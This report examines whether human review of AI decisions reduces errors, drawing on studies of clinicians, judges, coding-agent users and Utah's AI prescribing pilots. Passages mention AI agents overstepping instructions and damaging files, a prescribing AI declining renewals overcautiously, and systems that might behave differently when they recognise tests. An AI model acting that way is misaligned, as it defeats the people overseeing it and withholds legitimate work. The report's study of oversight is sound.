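*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the opposite weakness in the radiologists who read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of every level of experience rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 percent correctly, the middle group 25 percent and the most experienced 46 percent. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time,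 either because they followed the AI or because they made a mistake of their own.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a good system breaks down. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but had scripted its advice to be right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

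The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. The physicians' trust in the AI fell only slightly. Those who answered before seeing its advice also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers stayed about as accurate as before, so some of them seem to have blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes.

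At first, the physicians were less accurate than the AI they were checking. Later, when the AI was failing, they were more accurate than it was but less accurate than physicians working without it. Their review limited the damage, but a hospital would have limited it further by switching the system off.

The trial is also evidence against Zerilli and colleagues' hope that people stay alert when a system is poor, because the physicians kept following advice that was no better than a coin toss. It is only a partial test, since they had been told the system was excellent and had just one session to learn otherwise. People might scrutinize a tool more if they all knew from the first day that it was weak.

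### Judges and risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 percent did better, and appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic events.

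Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so these estimates depend on statistical assumptions. They suggest that giving every judge the power to override made decisions worse overall, but that a minority of judges improved them. A court that could identify those judges could give only them the power to override, though this would be hard to explain to the others.

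### People who approve an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write code or manage files often ask permission before they act, so their users are reviewers too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, only 47.7 percent of survey respondents believed they read the requests carefully. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

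To find out what users miss, Anthropic paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent of those that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

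The testers' mistakes overlapped with the automated check's instead of making up for them. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5 percent, which was lower than their catch rate for dangerous commands in general. Adding a human to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in interrupting users less often. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. The pattern fits independent evidence, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that human review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the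 request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

People did better in an experiment that described each request in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help plan a trip. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones.

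### Which reviewers pass the break-even test

Several of these studies give enough detail to estimate a catch rate and a false-override rate, which can be used to estimate the AI error rate above which review reduces mistakes.

| Reviewers | Source | Catch rate | False-override rate | Review helps if the AI errs more than | AI's error rate in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | *Augmentation or erosion?* | 20% | 20% | 51% | 30% |
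| Moderately experienced radiologists | *Augmentation or erosion?* | 25% | 19% | 43% | 30% |
| Very experienced radiologists | *Augmentation or erosion?* | 46% | 18% | 28% | 30% |
| Physicians, first ten heart sounds | Schlicker and colleagues | About 58% | About 16% | About 21% | 10% |
| Clinicians, kidney cases | Bentegeac and colleagues | At most 100% | At least 38% | At least 27% | About 23% |
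| Lay users approving every action | Yan | 60% | 6% | 9% | 39% |

In the heart-sound row, the catch rate comes from the last ten recordings, where every piece of advice was wrong. The false-override rate is the one that, combined with that catch rate, would produce the accuracy measured on the first ten. The kidney row is based on the assumptions most favourable to the clinicians, which are that the AI was also right whenever their first answer was correct, and that they caught all of its mistakes. Even then, they would have fallen short. But they were asked for their own diagnosis, and might have been less stubborn if they had only had to check the AI's.

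Only two groups pass, the most experienced radiologists narrowly and the lay users comfortably. Both checked systems that were wrong in at least 30 percent of cases. No group would have passed with a system that was wrong 1 percent of the time. The lay users came closest. They were ten times as likely to block a bad action as a good one, but they would have needed to be more than 99 times as likely.

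Review that causes more mistakes than it prevents can still reduce harm if the mistakes it prevents are much worse. Real users of Anthropic's agent reject about 3 percent of requests, which is a rough ceiling on their false-override rate. With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, their review would reduce the number of mistakes only if more than about 18 percent of commands were dangerous. If a dangerous command does 100 times as much harm as a needless refusal, their review would reduce total harm once more than about 0.2 percent of commands were dangerous. Inattentive review may then be better than none, but that matters little to a company that could run an automated check instead.

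### Asking the reviewer to judge first

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's advice is meant to protect them from automation bias, but neither trial that compared this with showing the advice first found that it made them more accurate. In the heart-sound trial, when all the advice was wrong, physicians who judged first gave the right final answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first scored 82 percent and those who saw the AI's advice first scored 85 percent. Those who saw the advice first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

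One reason may be that answering first doesn't protect people who are willing to abandon their answer. Everett and colleagues also saw signs of the reverse problem. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway, which would make the analysis much less valuable as a second opinion.

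The agency can still ask caseworkers to judge first, for practice and as a record that they considered the claim. To reduce mistakes, it should also keep the caseworker's and the AI's answers fixed and let a set rule or a third person settle disagreements. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that researchers have often found gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgments. The losses arise mostly when a person sees the AI's answer and then decides what to do with it.

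### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Designers often add an explanation or a confidence score to help reviewers decide when to trust the AI. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference. Explanations can even do harm, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer may persuade someone who would have doubted the answer alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations.

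The best reply to this pessimism is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study put people through a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 gave any participants that feedback. When people had both explanations and feedback, the person and the AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but with explanations and no feedback they did 0.31 worse.

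This makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations to believe without finding out which ones were wrong. But the favourable estimate rests on 24 results, and the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. The agency could test the idea by telling a randomly chosen half of its reviewers how they did on the auditor's files.

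Most workplaces provide very little feedback of this kind. A caseworker who wrongly approves the refusal of a claim may learn of the mistake months later if the claimant appeals, and never if the claimant gives up.

There is less evidence for classroom training. Bentegeac and colleagues mention a trial in a poorer country in which physicians took a course in AI literacy. Those who then used AI scored 71 percent, compared with 43 percent for those who didn't. The trial compared working with AI to working without it, so it can't show how much the course contributed. Zerilli and colleagues cite studies in which warning people about automation bias didn't reduce it. They are more hopeful about planting errors to keep reviewers alert and about holding people accountable for their accuracy, which lowered automation bias in one experiment.

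### Reviewing selected cases

The remaining fix is to give people only the work they do better than the machine. Few experiments had tested this by 2024, and only three of the more than 100 in the first meta-analysis divided the task between person and machine in advance. Their average effect was positive, but too uncertain to rule out a negative one. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't. They treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, since the studies may have differed in other ways.

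Selecting which actions people review only helps if the selection is reliable. Yan let one group of users set their own rules in advance, choosing whether the agent could do things like spend money or delete files freely, only with permission or not at all. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them. They had fewer requests to answer than people who were asked about every action, but they approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the other group. Overall they blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, while the other group blocked 60 percent. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the agent was already under control.

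People may pay more attention when the decision is larger. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 3 percent of requests to run a command but 39 percent of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Still, the difference suggests asking users to approve the plan and leaving individual commands to an automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

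### Rare failures, changing conditions and unfamiliar cases

Laboratory tasks probably overstate how well reviewers catch rare failures. In most of the studies above, the AI was wrong often enough for researchers to measure reviewers' performance within an hour. If the agency's software got one claim in 1,000 wrong, each of its ten caseworkers would see about ten mistakes a year, or one every five weeks. No experiment has tested people with mistakes that far apart, but the testers' decline from 17 to 5 percent within a single session suggests they would do worse.

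The same experiments may underrate what reviewers can do with unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study in which people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data, where human judgment is supposed to be most valuable. But participants in such studies usually see only the text or image the AI sees. They can't phone a claimant or draw on personal knowledge of her family. Because these experiments exclude what only the reviewer would know, they tend to find that human review adds nothing.

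There is little field evidence on whether people defer to AI less at work than in the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot assisted with consultations in real clinics. Researchers couldn't distinguish doctors' notes from consultations with and without its help, so the doctors don't seem to have copied its assessments. But the comparison can't show whether they would have caught a bad assessment.

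Changing conditions are the strongest reason to keep reviewing a system that is normally better than its reviewers. Suppose the agency's software gets 1 percent of claims wrong until the benefit rules change, and then gets 30 percent wrong until somebody notices. A caseworker who catches half of its mistakes and wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct decisions adds about 15 mistakes per 1,000 claims in normal times. During the failure, she removes a net 136 per 1,000. Reviewing every claim would reduce the year's mistakes only if such failures lasted more than about five weeks in total.

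An auditor would usually discover such a failure much sooner. If she spreads her 1,000 random files over the year, she checks about 20 a week. During the failure, each week's sample has a 96 percent chance of containing at least three wrong decisions, compared with about one in 1,000 in a normal week. But she could go months without noticing a fault that affects only a few hundred unusual claims. The person most likely to find that fault is a caseworker who regularly handles such claims and has time to ask a claimant what happened.

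## Whether one overseer can serve several purposes

A caseworker who knows the unusual claims and has time to phone claimants seems well suited to the agency's other oversight jobs too. She could sign for each decision, explain it to the claimant, keep up her own skills and watch for signs that the software has the wrong aim. American lawmakers similarly expect a "human in the loop" to secure public trust, guard against machine errors and preserve the "human element", according to an essay from the Social Science Research Council.

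But the five reasons for oversight call for different people, who need to see different things:

| Reason | Staffing | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Experienced caseworkers for selected claims; an auditor | Full files, claimants and the software's known failures; a random sample |
| Detecting misalignment | A few specialists independent of the developer | Transcripts, training details, internal models and unredacted evidence |
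| Assigning accountability | One senior official who can suspend the system | Test results before launch; records that let others reconstruct a decision |
| Democratic legitimacy | A minister or appointee; an appeal panel; a claimants' panel | Rules, thresholds and error rates, nearly all of them public |
| Preserving human skill | Many caseworkers and trainees, taking turns | Full files without the software's answer, then the right answer |

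Some of these jobs can be combined. The auditor's files, for example, also make good practice material for trainees. Combining jobs becomes a problem when doing one well gives a person a reason to do another badly.

### A reviewer who can be blamed

Suppose the agency holds the caseworker responsible for every claim she signs. If she fears blame for missing the software's mistakes, she may start overruling it whenever she has a doubt. If she is suspicious enough to catch 80 percent of its mistakes, she also overturns 11 percent of its correct decisions. If the software gets 1 percent of 100,000 claims wrong, her review would raise the number of wrong decisions from 1,000 to about 11,000.

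She may decide instead that agreeing with the software is safer. If she approves everything, 1,000 mistakes remain, fewer than the 2,480 left by her honest review. But the agency is then paying her only to sign, and she would keep signing if the software broke down. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux, concludes that approval given out of routine provides no oversight.

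The best evidence that people agree with software to protect themselves comes from a study of Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined what happened when judges who could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested were also given a recommendation. From June 2011, they were advised not to demand money bail if the predicted risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation added no information about the defendant. It still made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

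The new policy also told judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring, and Albright's estimate accounts for this. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without an algorithm. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant reoffends. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the courts now wanted, which would have had the same effect.

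*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a right one. In a randomised trial, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, American laypeople judged a physician more favourably for accepting AI advice that matched standard care. When the advice was non-standard, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore push doctors to follow the AI mainly in ordinary cases and leave them freer in unusual ones, where their own judgment is more likely to be useful.

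The agency can reduce the conflict by holding its head of claims responsible for the results. It can then judge caseworkers on whether they checked what they had the time and documents to check. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* similarly recommends looking for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat. It also recommends letting operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Caseworkers should still have to write down a reason for each decision other than the software's suggestion.

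### Secrets that the public can't check

An inspector looking for misalignment often has to promise not to publish what she sees, partly to protect the developer's business and partly to protect her own work. Suppose she has written 200 test claims to reveal whether the software hides complaints. If she publishes them, the developer may train the next version on them, and that version will then pass the test whatever its aims are.

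A member of the claimants' panel needs evidence she can repeat in public. If the inspector also sat on the panel, she might know why the software was unsafe but be unable to say. The other members couldn't tell whether her silence meant she had found nothing.

The agency should therefore give the two jobs to different people and agree in advance what information they will share. The inspector could publish her conclusion, the number of tests, the pass mark she set beforehand, and a list of what she withheld and who asked her to withhold it. She could release old test claims once she had replaced them, and show the current ones to a committee of parliament. Voters could remove the politicians who had seen the evidence, though they still couldn't check all of it themselves.

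### Practice on real claims

Caseworkers who practise on real claims make more mistakes than the software, but the agency can catch most of these by comparing the caseworker's answer with the software's before telling the claimant. A doctor can't make that comparison in the middle of a colonoscopy, so in medicine there is still more conflict between practising and avoiding mistakes.

Choosing the reviewers is harder. Angelova and colleagues estimated that only about one judge in ten improved on the bail algorithm by overriding it. If caseworkers are similar, the agency would make the fewest mistakes by letting the best three of its 30 trained staff do all the reviewing. The other 27 would get no practice on live claims, and the agency would struggle to replace the three when they left. It could instead let everyone practise but reserve the power to override for those who pass a test.

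Blame can also make practice less useful, because a trainee whose mistakes on practice claims count against her has a reason to look up the software's answer first. The agency should keep those mistakes out of disciplinary records and choose its reviewers by a supervised test. The EDPS's checklist suggests testing operators without the system from time to time. It also recommends rotating them between tasks so that they don't slip into habits, although rotation takes an expert away from the claims she knows best.

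### Closeness to the developer

An inspector should be independent of the company whose software she inspects, but people learn how a system works partly by working with its developers. Banks (2026, *Humans-around-the-loop*) argues that good oversight depends more on such relationships than on any skill a person can take from one job to the next. Professionals who use AI can help developers choose data, design monitoring and fit the system to the values of their work. Banks adds that these professionals also learn from one another, and that they have fewer reasons to consult a colleague when the software's output looks certain.

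The essay doesn't measure how much an outsider misses, but the investigation at OpenAI fits its argument, since the investigators learned substantially more on each return visit. However, an inspector who helps design the monitoring risks having to judge her own work later, and she may also come to like the people she is supposed to doubt.

Caseworkers and the auditor can be close to the developer, because the agency can test their work against claims with known answers. The inspector's conclusions are much harder to check, so she should ask the developer questions but not help build the system. The agency could also appoint two inspectors for four-year terms that begin two years apart. After the first two years, one of them would always have at least two years' experience, and neither would stay longer than four. A second inspector is expensive for one agency but cheap if many users of the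 same model share the cost.

### The price of 1,480 mistakes

The agency could decide that these arrangements are too complicated and keep having a caseworker review every claim. If the software gets 1 percent of 100,000 claims a year wrong and review raises that to 2.48 percent, the caseworkers correct 500 mistakes but introduce 1,980, a net increase of 1,480 wrong decisions a year. The reviews also take nearly 17,000 hours, which costs about €670,000 at €40 an hour.

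Most of the other reasons for oversight can't justify this harm, because the agency has less harmful ways to serve them. A named official can answer for the system without anyone signing each claim. The practice scheme keeps caseworkers skilled without adding mistakes. A caseworker reading one claim at a time also sees too little to detect misalignment.

Legitimacy and dignity are harder to dismiss, because someone might accept 1,480 extra mistakes so that a person decides every claim. Crootof and colleagues recognise that a regulator may want a human involved even if accuracy suffers. They think accepting lower accuracy is debatable when the aim is dignity and probably a problem when the aim is to have someone to blame. A manager has no right to make this choice for claimants. A minister or parliament might, but they should publish the number of extra mistakes when they make it.

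They could also let claimants choose. If 10,000 people a year asked for a human decision-maker, the extra mistakes would fall to about 148, and they would affect people who had accepted the risk. This works only if the agency tells claimants the two error rates in plain language.

Another possibility is to let caseworkers overturn refusals but not approvals. Suppose 30,000 of the software's decisions are refusals and 300 of those are wrong. The caseworkers would correct 150 of them and wrongly approve 594 other claims. The total number of mistakes would rise from 1,000 to 1,444, but half as many people would wrongly lose their benefits. Taxpayers would pay for the new mistakes, and a minister could defend that more easily than taking money from people entitled to it.

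Reviewing claims after the decision helps when the review covers fewer claims and the reviewers have better evidence. The delay alone wouldn't help, because the same caseworkers rechecking all 100,000 claims a week later would introduce the same 1,980 mistakes. Suppose instead that 2,000 claimants appeal, 300 of them against wrong decisions, and the appeal panel accepts 90 percent of the good appeals and 2 percent of the bad ones. The panel would correct 270 mistakes and introduce 34, leaving 764.

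EU law already works this way for online platforms. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that the Digital Services Act lets software make the first decision about removing a post but requires qualified staff to be involved afterwards. A benefits agency has less freedom to do this because, unless another exception applies, Article 22 of the GDPR requires a law authorising the software to decide alone. Someone who wrongly loses her benefits also goes without money while she waits for the panel, and many people never appeal. The agency should therefore still check a refusal in advance if it would leave a household with no income.

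It should also be careful with random checks. The EDPS's checklist gives sampling 10 percent of decision logs as an example. If caseworkers could overturn any of those 10,000 decisions on their own, they would correct 50 mistakes and introduce 198. The sample is useful for measuring the software, but a second person should confirm any change to a claim.

### One person or several layers

There is still a case for giving several jobs to one well-trained person with real authority. She sees how the problems connect, and she can't assume that a colleague has done the checking. A small clinic may have nobody else to appoint. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, one person can hold several roles.

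People who supervise AI agents already do several jobs. Mitchell and colleagues trace their role to three traditions: accident prevention in aviation, the authorisation of serious actions in the debate on autonomous weapons, and training feedback in machine learning. One click on "approve" can therefore serve as a safety check, permission and a training example, even if the user clicked only to continue working.

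The jobs also need different powers, so better training doesn't solve this. Crootof and colleagues note that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs insight into the software but not the power to overrule it. Someone whose only job is to absorb blame needs no power. The jobs need different knowledge too. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures.

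The alternative is to divide oversight into layers, and Gaube and colleagues propose at least three. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce the law and contracts.

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. Poor sound can make its transcripts inaccurate, especially when English isn't the applicant's first language, and the applicant may then get an unfairly low score. A hiring manager sees a warning about the sound or transcript and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups and can stop the system. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment. None of the three could easily do the others' work, because the hiring manager may not be able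 to detect a bias against a group from one interview, and the technician may miss one applicant's bad microphone when comparing average scores.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends layers of oversight, with the closest checks on high-value decisions and decisions that affect vulnerable people. It describes how each kind of oversight fails on its own. People who approve all decisions start approving them without scrutiny, people who monitor a system lose concentration, and people who review overall performance notice individual harm late.

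Adding layers can lead everyone to rely on someone else. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the hiring example in full, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two official overseers. The agency should name one person for each task and state whom that person must tell about a problem. It also needs people beyond those in the three layers, because all three layers exist to reduce risk, and none gives voters a say over the rules or maintains caseworkers' skills.

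A layered system need not take more time than checking every claim:

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the 5,000 least certain claims | 830 |
| Auditing 1,000 random files | 1,000 |
| Practising without AI and settling disagreements | 1,590 |
| Meeting claimants whom a refusal would leave with no income | 1,000 |
| Running the claimants' panel | Just under 800 |
| **Total** | **About 5,200** |

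That is less than a third of the time needed to spend ten minutes checking every claim. The total excludes time spent by the head of claims, the appeal panel and the inspectors, who would still be needed if every claim were checked.

Splitting the jobs among different people is the better default for an agency of this size, but one person can do several if they need similar information and don't conflict. The auditor can mark practice claims, and caseworkers on the practice rota can review live claims. The head of claims shouldn't hear appeals against a system she approved. A small office could share an auditor and an appeal panel with neighbouring offices.

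### Oversight with no stated purpose

Managers may prefer to leave the purpose vague. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that managers can use rules requiring human oversight to balance efficiency, compliance and liability. The law may treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a "supply chain input", and each form lets managers organise work and distribute blame differently. At the agency, a caseworker who signs every refusal resembles a final decision-maker, and a supervisor at a dashboard resembles a system operator. If the agency bought reviews in bulk from a contractor, the reviewers might be closer to a supply chain input.

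Goldenfein's further claim that studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight is too strong, since the most experienced radiologists and the lay users supervising an agent did reduce mistakes. But the argument helps explain why an organisation might keep reviewers who don't reduce mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe a "stand-in" role, in which a human is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop now have this role, though some may do useful work anyway.

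A vague purpose also makes compliance hard for regulators to check. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button, but a caseworker could meet all three requirements and never catch a mistake. An empirical test measures whether she catches mistakes, but it costs more and the result may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because its designers can always justify it afterwards.

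*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points out that Article 14 requires a capability, but regulators can observe only procedures, such as who received training. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks a provider could prove the capability by agreeing to pay if its human backup fails. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the law requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, even though the deployer controls many of its causes, including how the work is organised.

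If an agency stated the purpose of its oversight, a regulator could test much of this. If the agency says its caseworkers are there to catch errors, the regulator can test them with planted errors. A test of 1,100 claims, at ten minutes each, would take about 180 hours. If the purpose is accountability, the regulator can pick 20 old refusals and ask the named official to explain why she approved the system that made them. Fairness would still be difficult to test, because people disagree about what a fair result is. An agency that had stated its purpose in advance also couldn't respond to a failed error test by claiming that it had hired the caseworkers to protect claimants' dignity.

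## When oversight should be reduced or ended

Each reason for human oversight has its own condition for ending it, so an agency that has said why it appoints an overseer can also say when it could stop. Suppose the agency's software improves until it gets 1 percent of claims wrong, while the agency's best caseworkers, deciding claims alone, get 2 percent wrong. Many managers would end human oversight at that point, even though the result bears directly on only one of the reasons for it.

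| Reason | What would end it | Is an AI that errs half as often as the best people enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | A measured error rate below the reviewers' break-even point | Sometimes, for review of every case |
| Detecting misalignment | A reliable way to verify the system's aims | No |
| Assigning accountability | Another party who can answer and pay | No |
| Democratic legitimacy | A public decision that voters can reverse | No |
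| Preserving human skill | A secure fallback, or no further need for the skill | No |

### When to stop checking every claim

Even for catching errors, the right test is whether the software's error rate is below the caseworkers' break-even point of 3.8 percent, not whether it beats the best people. If the software gets 1 percent of claims wrong, the agency should stop having caseworkers check every claim. If it gets 10 percent wrong, their review would still help, even if the best of them got 20 percent wrong when working alone.

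The agency should write down its condition for ending universal review before it looks at any results. For example, it might require that an auditor find no more than five mistakes in 300 randomly chosen claims. Software with a 3.8 percent error rate would pass this test about 3 percent of the time, and software with a 1 percent error rate would pass about 92 percent of the time. The agency must also keep testing its caseworkers, since their break-even point can change.

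The auditor has to stay because her sample is the evidence that the software is still good enough to leave alone. Cutting her weekly sample from 20 files to five would save nearly 800 hours a year. But if a rule change pushed the error rate to 30 percent, she would take about two weeks to notice instead of one, and the extra week would mean about 560 more wrong decisions. If that happened once every five years, keeping the larger sample would cost less than €300 for each wrong decision it prevented.

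### What a clean record proves

Regulators often relax oversight after a run of cases in which nothing went wrong. A simple calculation shows how much such a run proves. If a system errs at rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

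The bound for *n* cases without a mistake is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 such cases the bound is 3 percent, and with 500 it is 0.6 percent. An auditor needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake to support an error rate below 0.1 percent. One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

This is a limit, not an estimate. A hundred cases without an error could come from a system that never errs or from one that errs 2 percent of the time, which would produce such a run about one time in eight.

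The cases must also be independent. If 500 claims arrive in 50 batches of ten, and the software always gets a whole batch right or a whole batch wrong, the auditor has only 50 independent cases, and the bound is 6 percent.

Changed conditions are a bigger problem, because the bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. New benefit rules, a different group of claimants or a software update can make the old cases poor evidence about future cases. After a major update, the cautious course is to restart the count.

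The calculation fails if a system recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because 500 clean cases, or any larger number, then show only how it behaves when tested. Random checks after launch help if the system can't tell which cases people will check, but they can still miss rare misconduct.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has some of the most detailed sunset conditions in use. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator to relax a state rule for one company's AI product for a limited time. Under one such agreement, Nolla Health began letting an AI prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne in October 2026.

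Physicians do less checking at each stage of the Utah pilot. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, physicians check 10 percent of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

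To move to the next stage, Nolla needs enough enrolled patients, 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page adds that the AI must not have missed any "hard stops", the rules that should prevent it from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant.

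The agreement test is fairly demanding. If physicians would disagree with the AI on 10 percent of patients, it would have only about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement on the first 100. The absence of serious adverse events is weaker evidence. Finding none in 100 patients is compatible with serious harm to as many as 3 percent, and acne creams so rarely cause serious harm that a careless system would probably pass too.

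The test for hard stops may be weaker still, because only patients who should trigger one count towards *n*. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger a stop and the AI stops for all five, it could still be missing up to 45 percent of such patients. (This figure comes from the full equation, because the shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases.) In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. A regulator could require such tests to include several hundred patients whom the AI should turn away.

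### Agreement is not accuracy

An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for common medicines, shows why agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians were to review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then check 5 to 10 percent a month. The plan listed agreement with physicians as a benchmark but set no pass mark.

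Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that every renewal still needed a physician's approval seven months after the launch. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. But the second physician saw only the disagreements, so this procedure could raise the measured agreement but not lower it. Nobody rechecked renewals that the first physician might have wrongly approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state had begun an independent review.

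Neither figure would meet the terms set for Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. A stricter standard for psychiatric medicines than for acne cream is reasonable, because a mistake could do more harm.

The state has also tightened Doctronic's conditions. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately before it can leave the first stage. This is sensible because 250 renewals that were mostly for blood pressure pills would be weak evidence about renewing antidepressants.

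Doctronic's own improvements could create a similar problem. Physicians judged the AI overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it had declined to renew and passed to them on clinical grounds, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. The system's earlier approvals would be poor evidence about cases it had refused before the tuning. Honest patients also don't test how the system handles deliberate misuse. Outside testers who tried to misuse it found possible weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

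In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, mainly because a physician still reviewed every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason applies only to the pilot's first stage, and the board was worried about what would happen when the AI authorised refills without that review.

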